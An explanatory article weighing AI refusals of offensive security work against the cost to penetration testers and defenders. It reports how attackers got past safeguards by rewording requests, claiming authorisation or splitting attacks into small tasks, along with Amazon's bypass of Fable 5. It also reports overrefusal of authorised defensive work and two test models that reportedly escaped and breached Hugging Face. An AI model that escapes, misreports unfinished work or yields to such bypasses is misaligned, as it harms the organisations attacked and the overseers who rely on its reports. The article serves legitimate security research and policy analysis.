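# Should AI models refuse offensive security work when refusals also block legitimate penetration testers?

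## How AI companies decide which security requests to refuse

Large language models can find flaws in software, write code that exploits them and explain how malware works. Security professionals and criminals both do this work, so the companies that build the models make them refuse some security requests. These companies and many safety advocates say the limits keep dangerous capabilities from people who could not otherwise get them. Many practitioners answer that the limits hinder defenders while attackers work without any. SecurityBrief, a trade news site, cites industry observers who believe that attackers already use comparable tools in private.

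Penetration testers attack a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses before criminals do. A red team, authorised by an organisation, imitates a real attacker while the organisation's defenders, the blue team, try to detect and stop the intrusion. Both jobs require exploits, which are code or methods that use a software flaw to make a system do something its owner did not intend. Testers write exploits because some flaws that look serious are harmless in practice, and a working exploit proves that a flaw can be used in an attack. Malware analysts take malicious software apart to learn what it does and how to detect it.

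Offensive security work is dual use, meaning useful for both defence and attack, and attackers and defenders would often type the same request. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request to scan a private codebase for the OWASP Top 10, a standard list of common web security flaws. The request may be a routine check by the team that owns the code, or it may be the first step of a break-in. The difference is whether the owner has given permission, which the model cannot verify because an attacker can also claim to have it.

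### From written policy to account ban

Suppose a penetration tester finds a flaw in the login page of a client's online shop and asks an AI model to write an exploit for it. The AI developer's usage policy, the written rules that every user accepts, applies first.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has the most explicit rules of the three large American developers. Its *Usage Policy* (2026), in force since 12 November, bans finding or exploiting vulnerabilities without the system owner's authorisation, as well as creating or distributing malware. It exempts security research, testing and tool development on systems that the user owns or has permission to test, and authorised bug bounties, in which an organisation pays outsiders to report flaws. The policy therefore allows the tester's exploit, provided that it is legal. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026), which announced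 this version in October, describes most of the changes as clarifications of existing rules.

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, cover the subject in a single line, which bans users from destroying, compromising or breaching "another's system or property", including through "malicious or abusive cyber activity". The text does not mention exploits or malware and has no exception for authorised penetration testing. A tester can reasonably argue that work ordered by a system's owner is neither malicious nor abusive, but has to infer this. OpenAI may also grant exceptions to particular partners case by case.

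Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024), last modified on 17 December 2024, bans content that facilitates malware, or that facilitates harm or disruption to other people's infrastructure and services. It does not mention exploits or penetration testing. Google may make exceptions for educational or scientific reasons, among others, and where substantial public benefits outweigh the harm.

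None of the three companies plainly forbids the tester's request, and Anthropic expressly permits it. The tester may still be refused, because the policy depends on whether the work is authorised, and the next layers have only the conversation as evidence of that.

The second layer is the model's training. Developers usually start from a detailed written policy, as Linder and colleagues describe, and derive example requests from it, some by hand and some by machine. They then train the model to refuse the harmful ones. Models vary a good deal in how much they refuse. *A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents* tested eight leading models on web-based attack tasks, and six of them never refused to identify vulnerabilities in real systems.

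Companies add classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that monitor a conversation and block requests or answers they classify as dangerous. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) called classifiers a particularly important part of the protection around Claude Fable 5, which the company had released that June as its most capable public model. Because the classifier is separate from the model, it can block a penetration tester's exploit even when the model would have written it.

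When a classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, the system notifies the user and passes the request to an older, weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. *How good is Fable 5 for cybersecurity*, by the security vendor MindFort, reports that in Anthropic's own evaluations Fable 5 made effectively no progress on offensive tasks once the safeguard fired. The tester may still get an exploit if Opus 4.8 can write it and that model's own safeguards allow it. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), reports that the switch happens in under 5% of sessions on average. That average covers all users, most of whom presumably never ask about security, so it is a poor guide to how often testers are switched.

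In the last layer, companies review accounts after the fact. Anthropic may warn, slow down, suspend or ban users it suspects of breaking the policy, but it says that running into a block is not in itself a sign of a violation. Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* help page describes automated detection and human review, with notices to the user, restrictions for repeat offenders and a right of appeal. Investigators at this stage can use evidence that classifiers don't have. OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) describes how the company banned ChatGPT accounts whose owners were developing a remote-access trojan and tools for stealing passwords. OpenAI linked the owners to Russian-speaking criminal groups partly because they had posted evidence of their activities in a Telegram channel for such groups. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) gives a total of 1.45 million banned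 accounts for the second half of 2025, but this covers violations of every kind, so it doesn't show how many bans were for security misuse.

### Anthropic's four categories

In July 2026 Anthropic published the list its Fable 5 classifiers use, which sorts security requests into four categories by how much they help attackers compared with defenders.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
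| Prohibited use | Ransomware; servers for controlling infected machines; tools for evading antivirus software | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing and red teaming; writing exploits; moving from one compromised machine to the next | Block for now |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly accessible systems; finding flaws that other tools already find | Allow many requests, block a large fraction |
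| Benign use | Secure coding; log analysis; taking malware apart | Allow, apart from mistakes |

The rules allow some of a security team's ordinary work and block some of it. Under these rules, an analyst who wants to understand a piece of malware should get help, but a colleague who wants to test the company's network should not. Anthropic acknowledges that defenders regularly use some of the prohibited techniques, such as evasion, but blocks them because attackers gain far more from them. This is a real loss for red teams, whose job includes getting past the blue team's detection tools.

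Anthropic placed penetration testing in the high-risk category because it imitates malicious activity by design. According to the company, legitimate and harmful cases differ in who is doing the work and under what authorisation. Anthropic does not dispute that penetration testing is valuable, but it cannot tell testers from attackers and judges attackers dangerous enough to justify refusing both. It expects to block such requests until it has better ways to limit access to "known good actors".

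Anthropic drew a finer distinction for finding vulnerabilities. It let Fable 5 look for flaws that other widely available models can find and tried to block the search for harder ones. The test is uplift, meaning what a model adds to an attacker's ability beyond the tools and models already available. Under this test, the line between allowed and blocked searches moves whenever a competitor releases a stronger model.

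Anthropic has since loosened its rules on finding flaws and largely kept its rules on exploiting them. Users at every access level can search source code for vulnerabilities with Claude Opus 5, which came out on 24 July, and MindFort reports that the model's classifiers fire far less often than Fable 5's. Kelly writes on the blog of the software vendor Waxell that Fable 5.1 may identify vulnerabilities but not develop exploits, and that it routes penetration testing requests to the Opus models. Kelly also relays Anthropic's estimate that users of its coding tool, Claude Code, would see about 60% fewer interventions per session than under Fable 5's earlier safeguards. Interventions can be correct or mistaken blocks, so the figure does not show how much mistaken blocks fell.

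Requests handed over to Opus still face cyber safeguards. In October, Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) still described the company's general models, including Opus 5.5, as having safeguards that "block most cyber work". In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) kept the division between general and vetted access. Fable 5.2 is open to everyone and has strong cyber safeguards. Mythos 5.2 is the same underlying model for organisations that apply for vetted access, a programme that loosens the safeguards for users whose identity and work the company has checked. Little seems to have changed since July for penetration testers outside such a programme.

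### Judging the content and ignoring the stated intent

In a paper published in February 2026, Linder and colleagues, mostly at the security firm Irregular, argue that sorting requests by topic is too crude and that trusting a user's stated purpose is worse. In one test, they asked models to search a company's cloud storage for files with names like "password", download them and erase the access logs. Three leading models refused one version of this request and carried out another that differed only in its opening words.

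Their alternative scores the technical substance of a request on five dimensions and disregards the user's stated purpose. Offensive action contribution is the share of an attack's total work that the model would do by complying. Offensive risk is the expected harm if the user intends to attack. Defensive benefit is how much the answer could improve someone's security, and expected frequency for legitimate users is how often defenders make such requests. Technical complexity, the level of expertise in the answer, counts both for and against complying, because a more expert answer adds more to what novice attackers and novice defenders can do.

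Four requests about the same Python codebase illustrate the first dimension. Checking the code for syntax errors contributes nothing to an attack. Finding security flaws is a minimal contribution, because an attacker would still have to work out how to use them. Writing an exploit for any flaws the model finds is a meaningful contribution. The contribution is greatest when the user also tells the model to look up vulnerable targets on Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices, and run the exploit against them, because the model then conducts most of the attack itself.

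The other dimensions can separate requests that look alike. Linder and colleagues compare two prompts about making a program start automatically, one on a Windows computer and one on a Cisco Meraki network device. MITRE ATT&CK, the standard catalogue of attack techniques, puts both under the same heading. The Irregular experts rated the Windows prompt as low-risk, simple and quite common among legitimate users, and the Cisco prompt as medium-risk, expert-level and uncommon. A company can set its own rule based on these scores. The strictest rule in the paper allows only requests with low offensive risk and at least moderate defensive benefit.

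Because the framework ignores stated intent, attackers can no longer use their easiest tactic, lying about their purpose, but an honest tester's exploit request gets the same score as a criminal's. Anthropic's categories have the same problem. Linder and colleagues suggest looser rules for users who have proved who they are.

The paper stresses that attackers can evade its scoring method by splitting an operation into many small requests, each of which contributes little and scores as harmless. An attacker might ask for a list of a program's flaws in one conversation, an explanation of how flaws of that type behave in another, and a short script that sends unusual input to a server in a third. The paper cites GTG-1002, an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in 2025, as a real case, and calls scoring single prompts "necessary but not sufficient". Detecting such a pattern requires monitoring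 across requests, which is difficult when a customer's contract stops the developer from keeping the customer's conversations. Anthropic began a public beta of a tool for that situation in November 2026. *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that the tool flags misuse spread over many requests while the data stays in the customer's own cloud.

Human experts assigned the scores and sometimes disagreed, for instance over how much skill it takes to extract data from the file where Windows networks store password records. A company handling millions of requests would need a classifier to do the scoring, and classifiers make mistakes.

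### The safety margin

Some of those mistakes are deliberate. A safety margin is the band of probably harmless requests that a company sets its classifier to block so that fewer harmful ones get through. Anthropic says a request must then look "very clearly safe" to pass. The company made the margin for Fable 5 much larger than for any earlier model, knowing that this would frustrate users. After the US government restricted the model in June over a reported way around its safeguards, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but raises more false alarms during routine coding and debugging.

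Refusing a legitimate request is called overrefusal, and the share of legitimate requests that a system refuses is its false refusal rate. Even a low rate can produce many refusals. Suppose a company receives 1,000,000 security requests, of which 1,000 are malicious, and can choose between two settings. The narrow setting catches 95% of the malicious requests and blocks 1% of the legitimate ones, or 9,990 requests. The wide setting catches 99% and blocks 5%, or 49,950.

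| Setting | Malicious requests caught | Malicious requests missed | Legitimate requests blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 950 | 50 | 9,990 |
| Wide | 990 | 10 | 49,950 |

Moving from the narrow setting to the wide one stops 40 more malicious requests and blocks 39,960 more legitimate ones, or 999 legitimate requests for each extra malicious one. The wide setting's overall average, about 50 legitimate requests blocked for every malicious one caught, greatly understates this tradeoff because the narrow setting would already have caught most of those malicious requests.

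In this example, the wider margin is justified only if letting one malicious request through does more than 999 times as much harm as turning one legitimate user away. That may well be true of help with a ransomware attack on a hospital, but it is almost certainly not true of a port scan, which only lists the services that a machine offers to the network.

The threshold also depends on how common attackers are. If 10,000 of the million requests were malicious and the percentages stayed the same, the wide setting would stop 400 more malicious requests and block 39,600 more legitimate ones, or 99 for each additional malicious request stopped. Both harms also depend on what happens after the block. A legitimate tester loses very little if the system passes the request to a weaker model that can do the job. Blocking an attacker prevents almost nothing if the attacker can get the same exploit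 from another company's model.

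## How often legitimate security work is refused, and at what cost

To judge whether a safeguard blocks too much, we need to know its false refusal rate, which is how often it refuses harmless requests. *CyberSecEval 2* (Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues, 2024), a set of security tests from Meta, introduced this measure. It added a collection of borderline prompts, harmless security questions that could look malicious to a model, to an earlier collection of requests for help with cyberattacks. A well-tuned model should answer the borderline prompts and refuse the attack requests. Several models refused fewer than 15% of the borderline prompts, and many still refused most of the attack requests. CodeLlama-70B, a coding model from Meta, refused 70% of the borderline prompts.

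Those models are long out of date. But according to *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (2026), a review of test sets for malicious code requests, later sets such as MOCHA adopted the idea of measuring safety and usefulness together.

A model could refuse every exploit a penetration tester asked for and still have a false refusal rate of zero on Meta's test. One of the sample attack requests is for a script that scans a network for services with remotely exploitable flaws. Testers routinely write such scripts, but the test counts a refusal as correct.

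General benchmarks of overrefusal reveal even less about security work. XSTest, which *Light Alignment Improves LLM Safety via Model Self-Reflection with a Single Neuron* (2026) still uses, contains 250 harmless and 200 harmful prompts on many subjects. OR-Bench measures only overrefusal, while FORTRESS also measures how often users can trick a model into giving harmful answers.

*A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents* tested a more recent generation of models, most of which never refused to look for flaws in real systems. It appeared on 31 May 2026, just before Anthropic released Fable 5 with much stricter classifiers, so its results are a poor guide to the refusals that Fable 5 users encountered a few weeks later.

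### Student defenders and three models from 2024

The most detailed measurement of refusals in real defensive work comes from the data company Scale AI. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) analyses 2,390 single-prompt, single-answer exchanges from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student blue teams defend live systems against professional red teams. The organisers had authorised everything the students were doing, so the researchers count every refusal as a mistake.

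| Exchanges | Share refused |
|---|---|
| All 2,390 | 12.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 19.5% |
| GPT-4o | 10.2% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 6.6% |
| System hardening | 43.8% |
| Malware analysis | 34.3% |
| Vulnerability assessment | 22.7% |
| Incident response | 18.9% |
| Log analysis | 0% |
| With / without attack vocabulary | 30.5% / 11.2% |
| With / without a mention of authorisation | 21.8% / 11.6% |

System hardening has the highest refusal rate of any task. This is odd, because hardening means closing unneeded services and tightening settings, which is of almost no use to an attacker.

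The way the researchers counted refusals may partly explain this. Their software counted an answer as a refusal if it contained any phrase from a set list. Some of the phrases are plain refusals, such as "I'm unable to". Others are warnings, such as "potentially malicious", which a helpful answer about malware or hardening might contain.

Three of the researchers checked 200 answers by hand. They found refusals in 35% of them, the software found refusals in 50%, and the two agreed on 80% of the answers. So 65 of the 100 answers the software flagged were real refusals, and it missed 5 refusals among the 100 it passed. These results don't show that the published rates are upper bounds, as Campbell and colleagues conclude. If the same error rates held across the whole dataset, about 189 of the 291 flagged answers would be real refusals, and the software would have missed about 105 more among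 the other 2,099. The total would be 294, or 12.3%, almost exactly the published figure. Five missed refusals are too few to confirm this, but the overall rate may well be about right. The rates for particular tasks are less certain, because some kinds of answer probably attract more stock warnings than others.

Attack vocabulary nearly tripled the refusal rate, but more than 250 of the 291 refusals were of prompts that contained none of the 11 words on the researchers' list, which includes "exploit" and "payload". The published percentages imply that only about 120 prompts contained any of them. Campbell and colleagues also trained statistical models to predict refusals. One that used embeddings, which are numerical representations of a prompt's overall meaning, scored 0.827 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Another that used only whether the prompt contained attack words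 or mentioned authorisation scored 0.572. The language models seem to have refused based on how much the whole request resembled an attack, so defenders could not reliably avoid refusals by dropping a few words.

Students who mentioned that their work was authorised got more refusals than those who did not. Campbell and colleagues suggest that models may associate such claims with attackers who lie about their purpose. To test this, they removed the references to authorisation from refused prompts and tried again. One student had asked Llama to write a tool that tries default passwords on every web application on a network, for use in a competition try-out. Llama refused, but when the prompt said "challenge" instead, it outlined how to build one. Across the group, the refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%.

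This evidence is weaker than it looks. A model may refuse a prompt on one attempt and answer it on the next. The researchers retried only prompts that had been refused, so the refusal rate could not have risen, and they do not report retrying the original wording for comparison. The paper's highest refusal rate, 50% for prompts that combined attack words with a mention of authorisation, is based on only about ten prompts, judging from the reported percentages.

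Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (1 September 2026) reports that Mythos 5.1 is somewhat more willing than Opus 5 to accept claims of authorisation that it cannot verify. Anthropic lists this among the model's weaknesses.

The students were defenders, and the three models would probably have refused penetration testers more often. Testers routinely ask about exploits and payloads, so the 30.5% refusal rate for prompts with attack vocabulary is likely a better estimate of what they would face than the 12.2% average.

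Refusals also do more harm when no human is there to rephrase the request. Campbell and colleagues describe an automated agent that must investigate an intrusion, analyse the malware and then harden the machine. At the study's refusal rates, the agent would complete all three steps about 30% of the time (0.811 × 0.657 × 0.562) if refusals at each step were independent. The real figure would probably be higher, because refusals tend to cluster on similar prompts. But an agent that fails at one step may still report the whole job as done, leaving the machine exposed.

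### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, had to do this kind of work during a real attack. An autonomous AI system had broken in through a malicious dataset, stolen credentials and moved through several internal clusters over a weekend. Rob T. Lee, writing for the security training organisation SANS, identifies the intruders as two OpenAI models that had escaped a test of their hacking abilities. For the test, OpenAI had made the models less likely to refuse cyber requests.

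Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company's responders had a log of more than 17,000 attacker actions and wanted AI agents to reconstruct the timeline, find out which credentials the intruder had touched and separate real damage from decoys. They first tried leading commercial models, whose safeguards blocked the requests. TechTarget's *Security vendors turn to multi-model, open AI to bypass guardrails* (2026) reports that Claude Opus and Fable "largely refused". The responders then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, meaning one that anyone can download and run on their own machines. With it, they did in hours what Hugging Face says would usually take days.

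By Anthropic's own standards, most of this work should have been allowed. Its July list of categories classes log analysis and taking malware apart as benign, and Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) describes the blocked tasks as malware analysis and incident-response analysis. The blocks were therefore either errors or results of the safety margin, unless the responders also asked for something more dangerous, which none of these accounts suggests.

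Scale AI's study found no refusals for log analysis. Hugging Face's requests were probably refused because of the logs it had to submit, which contained large volumes of real attack commands, exploit code and traces of the servers that had controlled the intrusion. Anthropic's description of the safeguards on Fable 5.1, a slightly later model, suggests how such material could trigger a block. A probe monitors the model's internal activity and flags anything related to cybersecurity, and a classifier then helps decide whether to block the conversation. Anthropic trained that classifier on examples of harmful exchanges, giving extra weight to long tasks that an agent carries out by itself. An agent working through thousands of attack commands could look very similar, which could explain the refusals if Fable 5's classifiers worked in much the same way.

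The harm from these refusals is harder to measure. Hugging Face's disclosure does not include how much time the responders lost by switching models. The company was also unusually well placed to switch because hosting open-weight models is its business. Fortune's *Hugging Face turns to Chinese open source AI* (2026) cites a report that the replacement, GLM-5.2, released in mid-June by the Beijing company Z.ai, was on a par with Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Running it in-house also kept the stolen credentials in the logs within Hugging Face's systems. A hospital with a small IT team and no spare hardware would have found it much harder to switch.

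Hugging Face complained in a technical account published later in July, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), that the safeguards treated "reverse-engineering an exploit the same as launching one". But it had said in the original disclosure that the experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". It passed its feedback to the companies concerned and advised other defenders to vet a capable model of their own and have it ready before an attack.

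### The "safety penalty"

In August, David J. Bianco of Cisco Talos, Cisco's security research arm, described the friction that safeguards add to legitimate security work as a "safety penalty". When a model refuses to explain a working exploit or decode disguised malware, an analyst has to do it by hand, and there may be no time for that during an attack. In Bianco's view, the penalty used to be worth accepting because the leading commercial models were far better than anything a security team could run itself. Open-weight models have since closed most of that gap while the safeguards on commercial models have tightened, so defenders increasingly put up with restrictions without getting a better model in return.

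Bianco gives no refusal rates and advises security teams to start by measuring their own. Most of the practitioners' case likewise consists of argument and personal experience, which show that refusals happen but not how often.

Paul Giorgi of the threat detection company ExtraHop told TechTarget about a lab exercise in which staff asked AI agents to investigate whether someone was exploiting a known flaw in Windows' DNS software, which translates website names into network addresses. Many of the models refused when the request named the flaw and asked about signs of exploitation. Giorgi's team then described the same investigation as a server making connections it had no reason to make, and listed the steps. Most models completed that version, but one major model refused every version. ExtraHop sells security products and has an interest in the debate, but the exercise is a good example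 of how refusals can force analysts to work around a tool by not naming the flaw they are investigating.

Software developers run into the same problem. *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), by a product engineer who blogs as techtipsy, describes asking Claude Code in November to look for easy security improvements in a product the engineer was responsible for. The tool found a flaw that needed a one-line fix, and then the safeguards stopped it. This looks like a plain mistake, because secure coding is benign under Anthropic's categories. techtipsy also wants to know whether attackers could adapt published exploit code for use against the product, but says that Claude hands such requests to an older model, which still resists. Anthropic's rules for high-risk dual use are meant to block adapting exploits, so a better classifier would fix the first problem, but only a change in policy would help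 with the second.

Defenders also spend money to get around refusals, and Bianco describes several ways they can do it. A team that buys its own hardware may wait months for the chips and needs specialists to run them. It can instead rent dedicated capacity for a model of its choice, but that capacity is often scarce. A gateway can detect refusals and send those prompts to a less restricted model, but the team then has to maintain two systems. Security vendors are building this kind of switching into their products. In July, 15 of them founded the Agentic SOC Alliance, which has proposed a design that lets a security team swap one AI model for another when a model declines a request. This spending suggests that refusals are more than a rare nuisance, though vendors also have other reasons not to depend on a single AI company.

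Joshua Saxe, who helped to invent the false refusal rate as one of the researchers behind *CyberSecEval 2*, argues in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* (2026) that restrictions harm defenders more than attackers. He points out that defenders are far more numerous, have far more computing power and control the software under attack, so they can check it with AI before they release it. Skilled attackers can already break into almost any organisation by traditional means and gain less from new tools. Saxe would make the cyber abilities of commercial models widely available and rely on monitoring, abuse detection and rapid response to catch misuse.

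The argument depends on defenders using the models quickly. Saxe acknowledges that what matters is who adopts the new abilities, how and how fast, and expects defenders to move fast because they are already losing. That is plausible for a large software company, but much less so for a small business that takes months to install an available patch.

### Fewer false positives, by Anthropic's definition

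Some security professionals accept safeguards. In IBM's *Can AI guardrails stop cyber threats*, for example, the engineer Jeff Crume treats them as part of the job, even though they may slow a model down. Anthropic acknowledges in its system card for Fable 5.1 that its classifiers will continue to block some benign and borderline uses out of caution. It says it chose a wider safety margin because the new model has stronger cyber abilities.

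Anthropic also reports that Fable 5.1's safeguards produce fewer false positives than Fable 5's did at launch, although they are still more likely to trigger than those on Opus 5. This fits with the company's estimated drop in Claude Code interventions, but neither comparison gives a false refusal rate.

Anthropic's system card defines false positives as "uses the classifier is not intended to block", and this definition matters more than the missing percentage. A false refusal rate usually includes every legitimate request that the system refuses. But Anthropic intends to block penetration testing, so Fable 5.1's refusal to write an exploit for a tester who has the client's written permission is not a false positive under this definition. Harmless requests inside the safety margin may be left out of the count for the same reason, which would explain how Anthropic could widen the margin and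 still report fewer false positives. The improvement is probably real for programmers whose debugging sessions used to set off the classifiers, but penetration testers would see little of it.

The classifiers block nearly all offensive work. They fired consistently on every test of cyber ability that Anthropic ran, so the company concludes that Fable 5.1 is no more useful for cyber tasks than its fallback, Opus 4.8. With the safeguards off, the same underlying model built complete exploits in 222 of 410 attempts against V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Few penetration testers need to break into Chrome, but whenever the classifiers catch an exploit, testers using the public version get none of that extra ability.

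## How much refusals hinder attackers

When a model refuses to write an exploit, it certainly hinders a penetration tester who needs one, but it protects people only if attackers can't get an equally good exploit another way in time to use it. Attackers can disguise the request, try another company's model, download an open-weight model or write the exploit themselves. Even a delay helps if defenders fix the flaw in the meantime.

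### What attackers have done with AI models

The best-documented case is GTG-1002, a campaign that Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and broke into a handful. Its operators chose the targets, and Claude Code then mapped each target's systems, looked for flaws, wrote and tested exploits, collected passwords and sorted the stolen data. In one sequence, Claude worked for one to four hours to find and exploit a flaw, while a human spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack.

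Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. That share doesn't show how much Claude added to the group's abilities, because a well-funded state group could have done much of the same work with its own staff, though more slowly. Claude mainly let a few people attack many targets at once. The group relied mostly on open-source penetration testing tools, and the operators had to check Claude's results because it sometimes reported stolen passwords that did not work.

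Claude's training to refuse harmful requests did little to stop the attackers. They claimed to work for legitimate security firms doing defensive tests, and their software split the attack into small tasks that each looked harmless. Anthropic's monitoring eventually detected the sustained pattern of activity, and the company banned the accounts.

Later cases involve more automation. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes a Russian espionage group whose AI agents checked whether security products could detect its malware and rebuilt it until the products no longer did. According to ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI*, Google's threat researchers described attackers who used AI agents to break into a cloud system and then plan, build and run a mass theft of passwords, all in under six hours. Otto's *Google says Russian-speaking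 hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (2026) reports that in November Google described an AI system called exploit_agent that carried out an attack on its own. Such tools are fast but leave many forensic traces, which makes them easier for defenders to notice.

These reports are good evidence that attackers use AI models and work faster with them, but much weaker evidence of how many break-ins would not have happened without them. The companies that publish the reports choose their most striking cases, and they sell both the models and the defences. None of the reports compares people of similar skill doing the same hacking task with and without a model, as a controlled study would.

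Capability tests don't show how much refusals hinder attackers. The model behind Fable 5.1 can often build a complete exploit for Chrome's JavaScript engine, but a criminal would still have to deliver it to a victim, avoid detection and make money from the access.

### Novices and experts

*Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) describes one of the clearest examples of AI helping a novice attacker. OALABS Research, which is not an AI company, obtained the working files of a hacker who had broken into at least 14 companies. He was a young man in Addis Ababa who had edited his CV on the compromised server he attacked from. He often gave Claude only vague instructions, and it researched the exposed services, looked for flaws, wrote exploits and collected data.

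He used Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, two of the best models available when they came out in late 2025. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one policy violation and Opus 4.5 flagged nine. Each time, he reworded the request, stressed that he had permission, and got the help he wanted. In Scale AI's study, models refused 12.2% of requests from authorised student defenders. The figures come from different models and count different things, but they give little sign that refusals separate attackers from defenders.

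A larger sample also suggests that attackers need little skill to get dangerous help. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, and gave each a risk score that combined the attacker's profile, the model's contribution and the actual or potential impact. Attackers' technical skill correlated only weakly with the rest of the score (0.28, where 1 is a perfect correlation).

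The kind of help mattered more. Of the 832 account holders, 560 used Claude to develop malware. Only 54 used it to move from one compromised machine to another, but their average risk score was 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole group. The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second, though Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise. The sample also leaves out attackers Anthropic failed to catch, and the scores measure how worrying an account looked, not how much damage its holder did.

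Expert attackers are harder to stop than novices and probably matter more. Linder and colleagues argue that a small fraction of attacks causes a disproportionate share of the harm, and that the risk is often concentrated among a few highly capable groups. If so, refusals could turn away thousands of novices but barely reduce the total harm.

The counterargument is that AI lets unskilled people cause damage that used to require an expert. The security writer Schneier, in *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability*, adds that people usually pick up a professional code of ethics during the years it takes to learn a dangerous skill. Someone who gets the ability from a model skips those years of learning.

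Some attackers fall between the two groups. Anthropic's September report describes a Chinese-speaking team, including two undergraduates, that had Claude search security products and network appliances for unknown flaws around the clock. One part of this effort turned up more than a dozen possible flaws in a month. One of the undergraduates had interned at a security company and was interviewing for an offensive hacking job. A model can save people like this months of work, and they know enough to check its results.

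### The Fable 5 export controls

In June 2026 the US government treated a gap in the refusals of Anthropic's Fable 5 as a national security matter. Anthropic had released the model to the public on 9 June, and had released Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards, to a small group of trusted partners. Amazon researchers then found a way to make Fable 5 identify software flaws that its safeguards should have stopped it from discussing. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw.

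After learning of Amazon's report, the government imposed export controls on 12 June, citing national security. The order barred foreign nationals everywhere, including Anthropic's non-citizen staff, from using either model, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls* (2026). Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

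The government had some reason to worry. Fable 5 shares its underlying model with Mythos 5, which Anthropic describes as better at finding and exploiting flaws than all but the most skilled human experts. If researchers could get past Fable 5's safeguards within days of its release, attackers might find a way to use much more of that ability.

Security researcher Katie Moussouris argued that the government had mistaken ordinary defensive work for an attack. Willison (2026), in *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, quotes her account of the tests. The Amazon researchers used open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code with flaws they had planted. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security issues, so they asked it to fix the code. They then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts that tested whether the fixes worked. Moussouris said that defenders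 find flaws, fix them and test the fixes this way every day, and that removing this ability would make the model worse at repairing software.

Anthropic also played down the danger. It found that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, could identify the same flaws. Every model it tested, including the small and much older Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one exploit demonstration. An attacker could therefore have got the same help without the bypass from Kimi K2.7, which is free to download.

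Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, but anyone with the test material can check the result for Kimi K2.7. A bigger problem is that known and planted flaws are relatively easy to find, and an easy test cannot distinguish a strong model from a weak one. The results show that what Amazon obtained was harmless, but not that the same technique would have been harmless on harder code. Anthropic answers that the technique gave access only to routine tasks inside the safety margin and to none of the abilities unique to Mythos.

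The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic trained its new classifier to block the technique. Judged by what attackers could already get elsewhere, the classifier prevented almost no harm and gave programmers more false alarms. It may still have been worthwhile if it also blocks the technique on harder targets, and it helped end a shutdown that had cut off every defender using the model.

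Anthropic has since proposed that the industry score such bypasses on four criteria. The first, capability gain, measures how far a bypass takes an attacker beyond existing tools, including weaker models. The other three are how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use and how easily others could discover it. The Amazon technique would score very low on capability gain.

### What attackers can use instead

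Open-weight models are the most obvious substitute. Their developers can train them to refuse, but anyone who downloads a model can alter it, and Uren calls the models' guardrails ineffective and easy to remove. However, a model with its refusals removed is at best as capable as the original.

Tools that criminals market as purpose-built hacking models may rely on commercial models. The February edition of Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reported that this was true of Xanthorox, which its sellers presented as their own model. Refusals and account bans by the large AI companies can therefore still hinder people who buy such tools.

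Attackers also use agent frameworks, programs that direct a general model through the stages of an intrusion. Many were made for penetration testers. Anthropic reports that PentAGI, which anyone can download, reproduces much of the structure behind GTG-1002. Google's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026) warns of intrusions by attackers using ARTEX and similar frameworks. Because these programs supply the planning, an attacker may be able to use a weaker model.

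In an independent evaluation cited by Uren, the open-weight model Kimi K2.5 was competitive with Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 on structured security tasks but worse at finding and exploiting flaws, which are the tasks classifiers try hardest to block. Kimi K2.5 came out in late January 2026, about two months after Opus 4.5 and six weeks after GPT-5.2. By June, according to the report cited in Fortune, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 was on a par with Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Stronger models already existed by then, and Anthropic has since released Mythos 5.2, so this comparison doesn't settle how far the best open-weight model trails today.

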